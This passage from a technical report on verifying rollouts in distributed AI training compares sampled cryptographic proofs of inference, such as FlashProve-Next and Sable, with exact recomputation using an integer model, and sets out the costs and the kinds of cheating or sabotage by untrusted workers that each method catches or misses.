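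Workers already hold the weights, so the proof doesn't need to hide them. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 Sable proofs reveal enough to reconstruct the weights, which makes Sable unsuitable for secret models but is harmless here. The organisers can choose a proof system that avoids the overhead of zero knowledge.

### Proving only a sample of the calculation

Some systems save time by proving only random parts of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the worker commits to every intermediate number in a run. The validator then picks one output and checks that it follows from its inputs and the right weights. It picks one of those inputs at random, checks it the same way, and repeats this back to the first layer.

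The first, simpler idea was to check numbers at random places. It failed because two models often differ noticeably only in the late layers, so a random check in an early layer would probably pass. A path from output to input always crosses the late layers and ends at the known prompt.

Proofs of this kind take milliseconds to make instead of minutes. In tests with an image classifier and the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, the method detected every model whose behaviour was very different from the required model's. Two direct ways of forging the intermediate numbers also failed. But the security argument covers only substitutes that behave substantially differently from the required model, so it doesn't cover the previous checkpoint or an 8-bit copy of the policy. The validator would also need to check how the worker chose its tokens.

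*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) works with the original floating-point model instead of an integer version. The worker runs ordinary inference software, records the intermediate numbers, and later proves a random selection of calculations and token choices. Each calculation only has to match within a rounding tolerance. In calibration tests on five models, Song found no false rejections among 1.85 million blocks of matrix and expert calculations. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time. The trainer could reuse a weight commitment for any number of proofs, but would need a new one, with a setup proof, for each checkpoint.

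The default settings tolerate errors in just under half of the computation and allow just under half of the tokens to break the sampling rule. If half of the calculations are wrong, each sample has a 50% chance of missing the fraud, so 105 samples all miss it with a probability of 1 in 2^105. Song needs that many because the worker's software picks the samples by hashing and can try again with a different hash. Even after 2^64 attempts, a cheating worker's chance of success stays below 1 in 2^40. To catch fraud in a tenth of the calculation, the total number of samples has to rise from 315 to 2,073, and proving takes about 6.6 times as long.

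These settings catch a worker that uses a small model for the whole answer, but not a saboteur that plants a short phrase. Song lists small changes to the tokens among the attacks the system doesn't try to stop.

A checkpoint that is one training step old may also pass. Rounding a number to 16 bits can change it by up to 0.4%, several times the earlier rough estimate of 0.06% for one training step, so any tolerance that allows for rounding by honest workers may hide the difference.

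### When a validator with the weights gains from a proof

If the organisers adopt an integer model, a validator can check rollouts exactly without a cryptographic proof. It runs the integer policy over the submitted text, repeats the seeded draws and compares the tokens. Solberg shows that a single pass over the text gives the same scores, bit for bit, as generating it token by token. Because integer arithmetic needs no tolerance for differences between GPUs, one wrong token is enough to reject a rollout, and a saboteur can't excuse altered tokens as near-ties.

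This exact check takes 1.24 seconds for 4,096 tokens, compared with 92.5 seconds for the proof. It also makes the use of an old checkpoint almost harmless, because the validator will detect any token that differs from the new checkpoint's output, and a rollout with no differences is exactly what the new checkpoint would have produced.

In exchange, the organisers would have to accept the integer model's lower accuracy and use special software to run it. With 32 requests at once, Solberg's version generates 79% as many tokens per second as an 8-bit floating-point version. Even so, the integer model is probably the more useful half of Sable for a training run.

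Proofs help when the organisers have to convince someone who can't rerun the policy. With Sable, a wrongly accused machine owner could prove the disputed rollout for about 6 cents, and a referee without a GPU could check the result. The owner would need a suitable GPU for a minute and a half, and the run would need to have used the integer model from the start, because a floating-point rollout would usually fail the proof.

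An outside auditor could similarly use proofs to confirm, long after the run, that particular rollouts came from particular checkpoints. The organisers would need to keep only the commitments and proofs, not every set of weights.

Proofs might also be useful for checking very large policies. Pogorelec reports that ordinary inference software ran Llama 4 Maverick on eight H100s, while checking a FlashProve proof requires only a CPU. A validator with little hardware could therefore check rollouts that it couldn't reproduce at reasonable speed. Before organisers could rely on this, FlashProve would have to cover the sampling rule and answers much longer than 1,024 tokens.

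Even a perfect proof shows only that the policy wrote the answer to a certain prompt. The validator still has to confirm that this was the assigned prompt and score the answer. Solberg notes that inserted text, such as a search result, counts as part of the prompt only if the checker can confirm its source. In an agent task, the worker would also need a separate proof for each turn, and each proof would have to cover all the earlier text again.

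A proof also can't stop a worker from selectively withholding answers. Solberg suggests counting refusals for each prompt, or requiring the worker to commit to answering before it receives the seed.
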